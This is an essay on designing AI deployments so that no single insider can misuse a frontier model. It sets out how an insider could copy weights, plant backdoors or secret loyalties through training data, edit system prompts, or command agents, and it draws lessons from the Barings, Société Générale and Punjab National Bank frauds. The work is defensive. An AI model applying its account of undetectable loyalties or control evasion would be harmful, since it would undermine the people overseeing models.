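# Designing AI deployments so that no single insider can direct a powerful model toward harm

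## What internal controls do and what an insider could do with a model

Internal controls are the rules, locks and records an organisation uses to protect its assets from error and from misuse by its own people. Businesses use them for money and stock, and armed forces and intelligence agencies use them for weapons and secrets. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, face the same problem with their models. Someone who works there may be able to copy a model, alter it or use it for private ends, through access the company granted for good reasons.

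From here on, "insider" means anyone, including contractors and executives, whose employer or client has given them access that an outsider lacks. Many writers use the word more narrowly. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) reserve it for people who abuse the trust placed in them and may do harm as a result. Britain's authority for personnel security used a similar definition for years, then in 2023 widened it to everyone who has or once had authorised access. The wider definition is better for designing controls, which have to apply to everyone because nobody knows in advance which colleague will betray the organisation.

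### Five ways to direct a model

Dana, an invented employee, is an engineer at an AI company who improves how its newest model answers questions about business software. Dana can talk to the internal version of the model, add examples to its training data and edit a file of instructions for the public product. Dana also tests new versions, so the job comes with read access to the storage where the company keeps them and the use of a few AI agents that write and run code. Dana's sister owns a software firm that is short of customers, and Dana could help her using only the access the job already provides.

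The most obvious abuse is to copy the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the developer loses all control over the copy, so its holder can train away the safety measures, misuse the model on a large scale or automate AI research with it. Dana could give the sister's firm a product that was very expensive to build. Because the company would still have its own copy, it might not notice the theft.

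Changing the model's training is slower but harder to detect. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and a person who can add to the data can shape the result. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank the results by sophistication. The least sophisticated is a steady bias, such as praise for the sister's firm in every comparison of suppliers, which evaluators can find by asking about the subject repeatedly. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. A developed secret loyalty is the hardest to find. It is a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests across many situations, with no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for that, but simpler forms already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable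 Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that developers can train openly available models to have proof-of-concept loyalties that no audit based on the model's answers alone can detect.

Insiders have an advantage here because companies draw most of the data for the later stages of training from private sources that outsiders can seldom reach. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also vet this data less strictly than the public text used earlier. Seniority may not matter much. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training through unauthorised changes, though the account comes from a single Chinese news source and few details are public.

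An insider could act more quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives a deployed model before any user's message. The edit requires no training run, and once it goes live it applies to every conversation that uses the prompt. Adding one line that tells the model to recommend the sister's firm would be enough. An insider who controls the settings of the safeguards around a model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, can similarly decide what gets through. These edits are cruder than a loyalty trained into the model. Anyone who reads the file can see them, but they may go unnoticed if no one does.

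Insiders can also use a version of the model without safeguards. Developers keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the released model's safety filters, so that testers can find out what the model can do without them. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic used such a variant of its Claude Mythos Preview model to measure how much it helped people with virology protocols. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that develops it, and lists privileged access by staff among its defining features. Staff often get access earlier, too. Mythos Preview was in use at Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. An insider with access to a helpful-only variant could get help with a cyberattack that the public version would refuse to give.

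Finally, an insider could command agents, which are AI models that act through tools and accounts, using their own permissions or a user's. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and the weights themselves. A person who gives orders to such an agent may therefore reach systems that their own login does not open. Insiders can also use agents in place of accomplices. A scheme that once took ten colleagues needed all ten to agree and keep quiet, which was an unplanned check on abuse.

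An insider can combine these levers, since an agent with the right permissions can alter training data or copy files. Executives may hold all five and often have the authority to override security controls. Insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service may be the hardest to stop. Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders, and acknowledged in February 2026 that its security did not yet cover the sophisticated ones.

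### The four functions that accounting keeps apart

Accountants faced this problem with cash, and their solution starts by dividing a transaction into separate functions. The University of North Texas' *Procedures for Segregation of Duties* defines four functions. Authorisation is reviewing and approving a transaction. Custody is having access to or control over an asset, and the university counts data as an asset, along with inventory and cash. Recordkeeping is creating and maintaining the records. Reconciliation is comparing two sets of records, such as the organisation's books and its bank statement, to find wrongly recorded or unauthorised transactions.

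In a charity that pays its suppliers by cheque, the treasurer might approve an invoice, a cashier write the cheque, a bookkeeper record it and a trustee compare the books with the bank statement. If the cashier also keeps the books, he can write a cheque to himself and record it as rent. If he also compares the books with the statement, nobody else will check. The University of Southern Mississippi's *Can an Internal Control be Compromised?* advises that no individual perform more than one of these four duties, but concedes that such a perfect environment does not exist. The University of Missouri System lists five duties, with managerial review as a separate one.

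The functions carry over to an AI company fairly well. The weights are an asset, and the staff who run the storage and servers have custody of them. Authorising means approving a training run or a release, and access logs are the books. For reconciliation, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums (short fingerprints computed from the weights) and signatures on each saved version. Someone outside the training team can use these to confirm that the model in service is the one the company approved.

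A cashier can detect a theft by counting the till, but someone can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the originals in place. Only records of who opened the files and what left the network can reveal the copying, so the person who could take the weights must not be able to edit those records.

### Six controls

Most of the controls that organisations use against insiders either divide these functions or make up for a division that is missing.

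- Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that no one person can authorise, carry out, record and check it. In a cinema one employee sells the tickets and another tears them at the door. A seller who pockets the money without issuing a ticket sends a customer straight to a colleague who will ask for one.
- Maker-checker, also called the four-eyes principle, is a rule that one person enters a transaction or change and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. A supermarket cashier keys in a refund and a supervisor approves it.
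- Mandatory rotation moves staff out of a post on a fixed schedule, so that a successor sees their work. When a retail chain moves its store managers every three years, a newcomer counts each stockroom.
- Compulsory leave is an unbroken absence, often two weeks, during which someone else does the person's job. The colleague who opens a bookkeeper's post that fortnight may find a reminder from a supplier whom the books show as paid.
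- Two-party control is a technical or physical lock that opens only when two authorised people act; armed forces call it two-person control. Many safe-deposit boxes need the customer's key and the bank's.
- Least privilege means giving each person or agent only the access that the current task needs. A hotel cleaner's card opens the rooms on one floor for the length of a shift.

Maker-checker and two-party control look alike, and one system can contain both. Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* describes a hand-held device for approving payments. Banks and other firms had several thousand in use by 1990. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, had to approve it. The device then produced an eight-digit code that proved to the receiving branch that the instruction was genuine. The clerk was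 the maker and the officers were the checkers, and withholding the code until both officers approved enforced two-party control. Managers chose each day which officers could approve, so two who had agreed to cheat could not count on being active together.

Even this lock could be weakened in small branches, where the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also serve as an approving officer under a second identity. The safeguard against abuse was then that colleagues in a small office would notice. All six controls are vulnerable to collusion and override. Collusion is two or more people who are meant to check each other working together to defeat the check. Override is the use of authority or an exception process to bypass a control that otherwise works. The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the manual that the US Congress's audit office (GAO) issues for federal agencies,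 advises managers to use segregation of duties against override, but adds that segregation cannot absolutely prevent override because employees may collude.

### From office rule to software rule

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Computer security had developed around military secrecy, with systems that rank people and documents by level and control who may read what. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses need different mechanisms because their concern is that someone will falsify their data. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held in response to the paper in October 1987.

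Clark and Wilson took two mechanisms from commercial practice. The first, the well-formed transaction, lets staff change data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. The second, separation of duty, splits each operation into parts and requires a different person for each. Separation of duty is needed because, as Nash and Poland explain, a system normally cannot directly verify that its records match the world and instead relies on several people who each vouch for a part.

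The rule that makes this enforceable, which Clark and Wilson labelled E2, is a list. Each entry has three elements:

(user, program, data items the program may touch for that user)

The system runs a program only if the combination of user, program and data appears on the list. Suppose the list allows Amal to run "enter invoice" on the supplier accounts and Bea to run "authorise payment" on them, but gives neither of them the other's program. Amal then cannot pay an invoice, regardless of office custom or pressure. To support the list, the system must also authenticate every user, make each program write to a log that allows additions only, and restrict changes to the programs and to the data they can act on. That last restriction matters a great deal, because anyone who can edit the list can give themselves both halves of the job. In an AI company the programs might be "submit training data"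 and "approve training run", and who maintains the list would matter just as much.

The simplest way to fill in such a list is static separation, which means that a person may never hold both roles. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, and supervisors authorise payment. Nash and Poland objected that real offices do not work like this. An idle purchasing officer helps to enter invoices when paperwork piles up, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But in a well-run office, the officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

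Dynamic separation captures this: a person may hold both roles, though not in the same transaction. In the version that Nash and Poland proposed, a user may act on an item if two conditions hold:

1. the user has permission for that type of action on that item;
2. the user has performed no other action on that item.

To enforce the rule, each invoice carries a label with a space for every step. The software fills in the name of whoever completes a step and blocks anyone whose name is already in another space. The check has to track individuals. Nash and Poland showed that several earlier proposals, based only on job titles, would have either let an officer verify his own entry or banned all officers from data entry.

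They also saw that staff work around a rule when it is too rigid. If the only authorised person in the office over lunch has already handled the invoice, staff will borrow a password to get the work done. Their remedy was to let a second person repeat the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, so that the first person can do the next step.

Static separation is easier to audit, since an auditor can check it from a list of roles. Dynamic separation suits small expert teams, such as engineers who review one another's code, but two people who take turns approving each other's work both have a reason to be lenient.

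### Preventing, detecting and limiting

GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards, and notes that how useful detection is depends on how quickly correction follows. A control can also limit the harm an event causes. For example, a daily withdrawal limit on a bank card caps the loss if a thief has the card and the code, even though it neither stops nor identifies him.

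Maker-checker and two-party control mainly prevent abuse, while rotation and compulsory leave mainly detect it, though they may also deter staff who know that a successor is coming. Least privilege limits damage to what the insider's access covers and prevents abuse of anything outside it. Segregation of duties can prevent abuse or expose it, depending on which functions it divides.

GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient. The University of Colorado (2008) explains in its own rules that investigating errors and recovering losses takes more resources than preventing them. For AI models, the choice between prevention and detection also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A company can restore an altered system prompt in minutes, so fast detection helps a good deal, even though it cannot recall the answers already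 given. If someone steals the model's weights, discovering the theft a month later may identify the culprit, but nobody can recall the stolen copy. Prevention, including limits on how much data can leave the network, is therefore far more valuable against theft.

Confusing the three effects also leads people to misread evidence. If a bank introduces compulsory leave and uncovers more fraud the next year, the policy may have improved detection while the amount of fraud stayed the same. A fall in discovered fraud could mean that staff have become more honest or that the checkers have stopped looking.

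This care is necessary because personnel security, Martin and Mercer write, relies heavily on established customs and practices, many of which have only a limited empirical basis. Each case below therefore covers what the control was, what evidence there is that it worked, and how someone defeated it or could have. A measured fall in losses or a controlled experiment is stronger evidence than long use without a known failure, since an insider who succeeds completely leaves no record of the failure.

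## Barings and Société Générale: keeping trading and record-keeping apart

Banks normally have different people make trades and record them. Traders in the front office agree the terms of a deal with an outside party. Back-office staff confirm those terms with that party, settle the payment and enter the deal in the books. Large banks also have a middle office, which tracks each trader's risks and profits. A trader who also controls the back office can hide a losing deal by recording it where nobody will look.

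Barings collapsed in 1995 after one man had run both trading and record-keeping in Singapore. Société Générale lost €4.9bn in January 2008, even though many people checked its trader's work and he had no formal authority over them.

### Barings: one man in both offices

Nick Leeson began trading in Singapore in 1992 for a subsidiary of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, a case study of the collapse, he became the subsidiary's general manager in June 1993. That put him in charge of both the traders and the office that processed their settlement paperwork. His official business was arbitrage, buying a contract on one exchange and selling its equivalent on another where the price is slightly higher. Arbitrage carries little risk and normally earns little money.

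Leeson hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888. Error accounts hold trades made by mistake. If a clerk buys ten contracts when the client wanted one, the other nine sit in the error account until someone sells them. Account 88888 was meant for errors by inexperienced traders, and staff had to clear it every day. Over the next two years, Leeson instead used it for losses from his own trading, while his official business appeared to make large profits. He could do this because he also ran the back office in Singapore. An independent back office would have asked him on the first evening why the account still held a balance.

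Leeson also controlled the records. The Independent reported that staff had standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's records and give him the other. He entered false information in the exchange's accounting system and misled the bank's external auditor, Coopers & Lybrand.

By the end of 1994 the hidden losses had passed £200m. The Independent judged that Barings could still have survived them. But Leeson had also sold well over 37,000 "straddles" in fourteen months, according to the teaching case *Not Just One Man*. The seller of a straddle collects a fee upfront and keeps all of it if a share index ends at an agreed level, but loses more the further the index moves from that level in either direction. In January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe and Japanese shares fell. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) recounts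 that at one point in early February Leeson had recovered that year's losses. In the last two weeks of the month, every market where he had open positions turned against him.

*'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'*, a journal article, puts Barings' loss at £827m. The loss exceeded the bank's entire capital, and about three-quarters of it arose in the final two months.

Internal auditors examined Barings' Singapore business in July 1994 and found no unauthorised trades. But they warned that Leeson could make a deal and then have it processed on his own instructions, according to Pirani's *Case Study*, an account by a risk-management firm. His managers left him in charge of both trading and settlements. The head of the Singapore office did not accept until February 1995 that somebody else should run settlements. If Barings had made that change in the autumn of 1994,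 it would probably have found a loss it could survive.

Barings had other failings besides Leeson's double role. The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), was presented to Parliament on 18 July 1995, and Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record, contains the government's statement on it. Barings' managers never questioned how supposedly riskless arbitrage could earn so much. Throughout 1994, nobody at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson. Some information about the secret account was available in London, but nobody there analysed it. Either a separate head of settlements or an attentive boss might have exposed him.

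The Governor of the Bank of England chaired the inquiry, and the journal article argued that the inquiry spared the Bank, which supervised Barings. That is a fair objection to how the inquiry assigned blame, but it does not affect the evidence about Leeson's two jobs.

### Société Générale: separate on paper

Thirteen years after Barings, Société Générale kept trading and record-keeping apart. Jérôme Kerviel traded on a desk called Delta One, while the middle and back offices belonged to a separate operations division. Accountants, risk managers and compliance officers each had their own departments. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) stressed that its equities business had no mandate to bet on whether markets would rise or fall. Traders like Kerviel held pairs of similar portfolios whose gains and losses would offset each other, and earned a small margin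 on the difference.

Kerviel placed real bets and then invented trades to balance them. If he bought €1bn of futures on the German share index, he could record a false sale of €1bn, and the risk system would subtract one from the other and show almost no exposure. The desk's limit on net positions was €125m, and his manager monitored it satisfactorily. A limit on gross positions would have added the two amounts together, but the bank had no such limit.

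*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, identified 947 invented trades that hid the size of his bets. Another 115 entries were pairs of false trades that hid profits, because large profits would also have given him away. In one pair he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling them at €53, for a fictitious loss of €22.7m. He also used at least nine false accounting adjustments.

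Kerviel's hidden positions stayed below €150m until the end of 2006. They passed €5bn in March 2007 and €30bn later that year, and by December he had made €1.5bn that the bank did not know about. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a €49bn bet that shares would rise. The position was larger than the bank's capital, and Société Générale later said this left it no choice but to sell. It sold over three days in a falling market and lost €6.4bn, or €4.9bn after subtracting his secret profit.

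Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and spent five years in its middle offices before he became a trader, so he knew the procedures for processing and checking trades very well, according to Société Générale. Back-office staff waited to confirm some types of trade until shortly before they took effect, and sought no confirmation at all for trades with a subsidiary. Kerviel chose types that gave him time to delete each false trade before anyone confirmed or settled it, and then entered a new one. He also varied the types, so that the same checker seldom dealt with him twice.

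The separation was also weaker in practice than on the organisation chart. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, reprimanded the bank in July 2008 and fined it €4m. Its decision, in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), rests partly on a rule that the people who make trades must be strictly independent of those who validate them. The assistants who recorded trades for the desk reported to the operations division, but the regulator found that they were not independent enough of the traders. The traders also had very wide rights to create, change and delete trades in the computer system. The bank's project to remove those rights had not yet reached Delta One.

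The accounting adjustments had the same defect. Only assistants were supposed to enter them, but Société Générale's software also accepted them from traders, so Kerviel could do both the trading and the record-keeping. Clark and Wilson's list of permissions was meant to prevent this.

The inspectors also suspected Kerviel's assistant, who had entered more than a hundred of the false trades and seven adjustments of over €50m, when adjustments rarely exceeded €1m. They could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation and left it to the courts to confirm any collusion, but only Kerviel stood trial.

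For eleven weeks in early 2007 Kerviel had no direct manager either, because the previous one had resigned and the bank put nobody else in charge of the desk's daily work. In March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account, much as Leeson had controlled his own books. By the end of that month his hidden bet on share indices had reached €5.5bn.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors found 74 "alerts", their term for e-mail exchanges in which control staff dealt with an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. The fraud directly caused 39 of them and contributed to another 25. The inspectors could not connect the remaining 10 to it.

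Some of the anomalies were obvious. One trade fell due on a Saturday, when markets are closed. In June 2007 accountants found that the bank's records differed from a subsidiary's by €1.1bn on one set of trades and €0.5bn on another. They asked the operations division about it, accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their superiors. The risk department raised 25 of the alerts, blamed them on recurring problems with recording trades, and made sure the figures returned to normal.

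The inspectors found only three cases in which staff departed from procedure on a control that could have revealed the fraud. The procedures required staff to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel helped them do so by promptly correcting or deleting the trade in question. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that advised the bank's board, concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true.

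Auditors describe this as the difference between form and substance. A check of form establishes that a record is complete and agrees with other records, while a check of substance establishes that what the record describes exists. Eight of Kerviel's last false trades underwent both checks.

On 7 January 2008 the risk department's daily figures showed a very large exposure to a single broker. A member of the trading division's support team asked Kerviel about it the next day, and later admitted not understanding his answer. Kerviel deleted the eight trades on 9 January. The exposure disappeared from the figures, and by the next morning both departments considered the problem solved.

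Meanwhile, accountants elsewhere in the bank were calculating how much capital it had to hold against its risks. They were using data received on 8 January, which still included the deleted trades, so their result was about €3bn too high. On 15 January they asked for an explanation. They learned that the trades no longer existed, but kept asking what had replaced them. Two days later they called Kerviel to a meeting and asked for a signed contract. He named a different bank as the true counterparty and sent a forged e-mail to support the story. On Saturday 19 January managers contacted that bank and discovered that the deal was fictitious. By the following afternoon they knew the size of his position.

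The second check succeeded because the accountants had a copy of the records that Kerviel could not alter, and because someone finally asked an outsider who had no reason to protect Kerviel. Both safeguards would be useful in an AI company. A reviewer who confirms only that a training run has an approval attached has not checked the run itself. To do that, the reviewer needs the data that actually went into the run, from a store that the engineer who ran it cannot edit.

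Two months earlier, in November 2007, Eurex, the exchange on which Kerviel did much of his trading, had sent the bank two letters asking about his trades. One mentioned purchases of 6,000 index futures, worth nearly €1.2bn, within two hours. The compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanations and checked them only by sending them to his manager, who did not react.

His official results should also have prompted questions. He declared earnings of €43m for 2007, six times the previous year's figure. Supposedly, €25m of this came from a form of arbitrage he had begun in July, but the inspectors could account for only about €3m when they recalculated it trade by trade. As at Barings, managers accepted unusual profits from an activity that could not have produced them. His bonus rose from €60,000 for 2006 to €300,000 for 2007, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special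 Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008).

The checkers had little time to investigate further. Trade volume had doubled in a year, the front office had grown from 4 to 23 people in two years, and the middle office was short-staffed throughout 2007.

A fortnight away with someone else running his portfolios might well have exposed Kerviel, because he had to replace each false trade before a check reached it. He told investigators that he took only four days' holiday in 2007 and that this alone should have alerted his managers, according to ENN's *Kerviel says SocGen must have known of his trades*. The head of Delta One formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times, but accepted his explanation that his father had died. The Commission bancaire criticised Kerviel's managers for not enforcing the bank's leave procedure.

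Kerviel maintained that his superiors must have known, telling investigators that nobody could make such profits with small positions (prosecutors confirmed this testimony to AP, 2008). The French news site Mediapart later described a report whose author thought it barely plausible, given the growing number of alerts, that his direct superior did not know. The bank's inspectors concluded that his managers knew neither the size of his positions nor how he hid them, although one had tolerated smaller unauthorised intraday bets. Their conclusion deserves some caution because they worked for the bank and could not interview that manager, who had left. If Kerviel was right, the problem was partly that managers let a profitable employee ignore the rules, which dividing duties among the staff below them would not have prevented.

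Barings could have removed Leeson's main means of concealment by appointing one independent person to run settlements. Société Générale already had several departments of independent staff, and another with the same procedures would probably also have e-mailed Kerviel and accepted his answer. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) lists the more specific controls that the bank added after the fraud: limits on the gross size of positions, checks on cancelled and altered trades, stricter confirmation of trades with subsidiaries, and a team dedicated to preventing fraud. Nearly 200 people worked on the programme, which was expected to cost more than €100m over two years.

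### Evidence from larger samples

The Barings and Société Générale failures cannot show how well segregation of duties usually works. They are well known because the losses were enormous, whereas frauds that an independent back office stops early seldom lead to a public inquiry. Société Générale's inspectors searched the bank's other trading businesses for the same techniques and found no further cases. This is weak evidence that such fraud was uncommon at the bank, but it does not show how many people the controls deterred.

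A larger body of evidence comes from disclosures required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Listed companies must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in their controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied the disclosures of 261 companies. Lack of segregation of duties was a recurring problem, and companies with poor controls usually spent too little on accounting.

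*Accruals Quality and Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) then tested whether such weaknesses matter. It took 705 companies that had disclosed at least one and measured how well the income and costs each had booked in advance matched the cash that later came in or went out. Companies with weaknesses made poorer estimates, but this relationship came from company-wide weaknesses, and the paper found none for weaknesses confined to particular accounts.

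These studies compare companies that differ in many other ways. In a related paper, the same three researchers found that companies with material weaknesses tend to be smaller, younger, financially weaker or growing fast, any of which could produce bad estimates by itself. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) came closer to testing cause and effect. Companies whose auditors confirmed that they had repaired their controls went on to report better-quality figures than companies that had not repaired theirs. But a company that repairs its controls often hires better accountants at the same time, and separating duties is only one of many possible repairs.

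These results concern the quality of published accounts, and segregation of duties is only one of the controls they cover. They don't measure how much fraud a company prevents by dividing a task between two people. This is much weaker support than one would expect for a rule that auditors and regulators treat as basic. The case for the rule rests mainly on its logic and on disasters such as Barings, where the lack of segregation made concealment easy.

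## Punjab National Bank: approval by a second person that failed

Segregation of duties assigns whole jobs, such as trading and settlement, to different people. Maker-checker applies the same idea to each transaction. Banks require more approvers, and more senior ones, for larger sums, according to Deccan Herald.

Suppose a branch sends a bank in Frankfurt an instruction to pay out $2m. The instruction goes over SWIFT, a network that carries messages between banks but no money. One employee, the maker, enters the amount, recipient and date. A second, the verifier, checks the message against the customer's paperwork, and in some banks a third, the authoriser, releases it. The branch also records the matching liability in its core banking system, the ledger that shows what the bank owes. Someone outside the branch can then check the work of the people who approved the message by comparing the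 messages with the ledger, a process called reconciliation. The debt will either be in the ledger, where their managers can see it, or be missing, in which case the two records will disagree.

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank (PNB), one of India's largest state-controlled banks, disclosed a fraud at its Brady House branch in Mumbai that both the approvals and the reconciliation had failed to catch.

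### Guarantees missing from the ledger

The fraud used letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that let an importer borrow abroad. For example, a jeweller in Mumbai might owe a diamond supplier in Antwerp $1m and want to borrow it from an overseas bank because interest rates are lower abroad. The overseas bank asks for a guarantee from a bank in India. PNB sends the guarantee over SWIFT, and the overseas bank lends the $1m. The jeweller has to repay the loan with interest on a fixed date, and PNB has to pay if the jeweller doesn't.

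A London judge considered statements from PNB officials about the bank's rules when India asked Britain to extradite the jeweller Nirav Modi. According to *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (Goozée, 2021), the head of the branch had to approve each letter, and the customer needed an agreed credit limit or a cash deposit worth 110% of the guarantee. Staff in the foreign exchange department then sent the SWIFT message, entered the liability in the ledger and charged a commission.

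Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, joined that department in April 2010. PNB's investigators dated the first fraudulent letters, worth $15.5m, to March 2011, according to Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018). The investigators concluded that he had authorised more than 1,200 by the time he retired in May 2017. The letters went to companies linked to Modi and his uncle, Mehul Choksi, and the branch did not enter them in the ledger.

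This could continue for six years because the companies used money borrowed on new letters to repay loans backed by old ones. The overseas banks got their money back and had no reason to complain. When the borrowing stopped, 150 letters issued to Modi's firms between February and May 2017, totaling 65bn rupees (about $1bn), remained unpaid. PNB should have charged 2.4bn rupees in commission on those letters but had collected only 78m, so its fee income was another possible clue.

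The fraud surfaced in January 2018, when Modi's firms asked for new letters and officials demanded a full cash deposit. According to ISAS's *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (2018), the firms replied that they had never needed one before. The officials looked for the earlier letters and found no ledger entries for them. PNB told the stock exchanges on 14 February that the fraud came to 114bn rupees ($1.77bn). By mid-March the figure had reached 135.4bn rupees (about $2bn), according to Eastern Mirror's *PSBs to link SWIFT with Core Banking Solution by April 30* (2018).

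Shetty's departure helped expose the scheme, but the scheme might have continued without him. An employee who took over some of his work told investigators that, in December 2017, her manager said Modi had asked him to keep issuing letters without ledger entries, as Shetty had done. She had already sent six, and could not get them entered in the ledger until 11 January.

### The proceedings in 2026

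Modi and Choksi deny wrongdoing, and Shetty's lawyer has said his client is not guilty. Modi accepted that PNB had issued the letters to his firms, but his lawyers argued that the bank had knowingly given the firms a largely unsecured credit facility for years and that nobody was misled. Goozée did not find this plausible, because the letters were missing from the ledger and the firms could not produce any document approving such a facility. But he had to decide only whether there was enough evidence for a trial, and he found that there was.

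In March 2026 a British court refused to reopen Modi's appeal against extradition, according to Three Raymond Buildings (2026), the barristers' chambers that acted for India. Reports published that July contradict each other. The New Indian Express' *Nirav Modi loses final legal challenge in Europe* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said he had also lost at the European Court of Human Rights and that Britain had begun to arrange his handover. Three weeks later India's foreign ministry said the British proceedings were still under way, and *Nirav Modi Extradition Awaits UK Court Ruling* (2026) described him as still pursuing remedies at the European court.

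Choksi has been in a Belgian jail since April 2025. Belgium's top court rejected his last appeal that December, but he was still there in early September 2026, according to *India renews Choksi extradition push* (Raj, 2026). In India, an order from the main criminal case, published by RawLaw (2025), lists Shetty as the third accused and Manoj Kharat, a junior colleague, as the fourth. The account of what each of them did therefore rests on allegations by the bank and the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal police.

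### Two user names

The CBI's first court papers described passwords that let Shetty, and at times a more junior official, both send and review a message, according to Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018). A later charge sheet, reported in The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017*, describes a different division of labour for ten letters that the branch issued in one day, with Kharat as both maker and verifier and Shetty as authoriser. That arrangement may even have met the bank's requirement at the time that two people handle each message.

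Kharat's uncle told reporters that his nephew was following orders and did not know what he was doing. The CBI alleges that Shetty took 10m rupees from Choksi's companies, according to ThePrint.

Which control failed depends on whose account is right. If Kharat understood the scheme, the two men colluded. If he did as his superior told him, PNB had chosen a checker who was in no position to refuse. If Shetty logged in with someone else's password, no second person checked the messages. The SWIFT log could show the same two user names in each case, so an auditor who confirmed only that two users had handled every message would have found nothing wrong.

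The remedies also differ. A fingerprint reader or a personal security key makes it much harder to borrow a colleague's identity, but a frightened subordinate can still press his own finger to the reader. Choosing the checker from another department protects against pressure from a boss and makes collusion harder, though still possible. Psychologists have tested a separate question in the laboratory, whether working in pairs makes people more honest.

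Sharing passwords may have seemed normal at PNB. A senior executive told Reuters that it was not best practice but happened when customers flooded in: "You do somebody else's work, somebody else does your work." Nash and Poland had warned about this habit in offices where rigid rules held up the work. Shetty's colleagues also depended on him to operate SWIFT. Two of them said in Onmanorama's *PNB Fraud* (2018) that he declined to show colleagues how to use it and that nobody used it when he was away.

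A limit on transaction amounts should have required a more senior employee to approve the letters. An employee of Shetty's rank could approve transactions of up to 2.5m rupees, about $39,000, without a superior's signature. The ten letters in the charge sheet averaged $2.8m, roughly seventy times that limit. PNB's investigators found that he had unlimited approval powers, but they did not explain how he got them.

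### A daily comparison that was not made

PNB had not linked SWIFT to its ledger, so staff had to type each transaction into both systems. Most big international banks had begun to connect the two in the 1990s. PNB instead required the branch to compare its SWIFT messages with the ledger by hand every day. The bank's investigators concluded that doing this one task "would have nailed the whole act at the incipient stage".

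The rule also required Brady House to send its reconciliation reports to a regional office every month, so that someone outside the branch would notice if the work stopped. In 2017 the office received two of the twelve reports and still certified that the branch had complied. A missing report should have alerted the office, but it could issue the certificate without having the reports.

A comparison of messages with ledger entries also has to start from the message log, because a reviewer who starts from the ledger and looks up the message behind each entry will never find a message that has no entry. A partner at one of PNB's external audit firms said that auditors could not have detected the fraud because it was off the books. That is true of an audit that starts from the books, but the SWIFT messages existed, and so did the records of PNB's accounts at banks abroad, where the borrowed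 money arrived.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, had told banks in August 2016 to check those overseas accounts against their own records. It also asked PNB about its use of SWIFT. According to Firstpost, the CBI alleges that senior managers sent a misleading reply in October 2016, saying that SWIFT messages went out only after staff had made the ledger entries. The Reserve Bank could have tested that statement by sampling messages from Brady House and looking for the matching entries.

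### Auditors and a posting that lasted seven years

Several groups of auditors had the opportunity to examine the branch. Internal auditors were supposed to check all SWIFT transactions daily, and outside accounting firms visited every quarter. PNB's senior inspectors went there ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse. A former Reserve Bank official said that internal auditors sometimes "blindly" signed whatever they received. Police arrested two of the auditors who had worked alongside Shetty.

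One outside auditor asked in 2011 or 2012 why Modi was getting so much credit. He said PNB executives told him to let it go this time and promised to take steps. PNB used 18 outside audit firms in seven years. Changing auditors may keep them from growing too close to a client, but none of these firms stayed long enough to study the bank in depth.

The branch's success was another warning sign, as Leeson's and Kerviel's profits had been. Its import and export business reached $3.3bn in the year to March 2017, up by half from two years earlier, largely because of Modi's firms. PNB's investigators thought the regional office should have questioned this growth.

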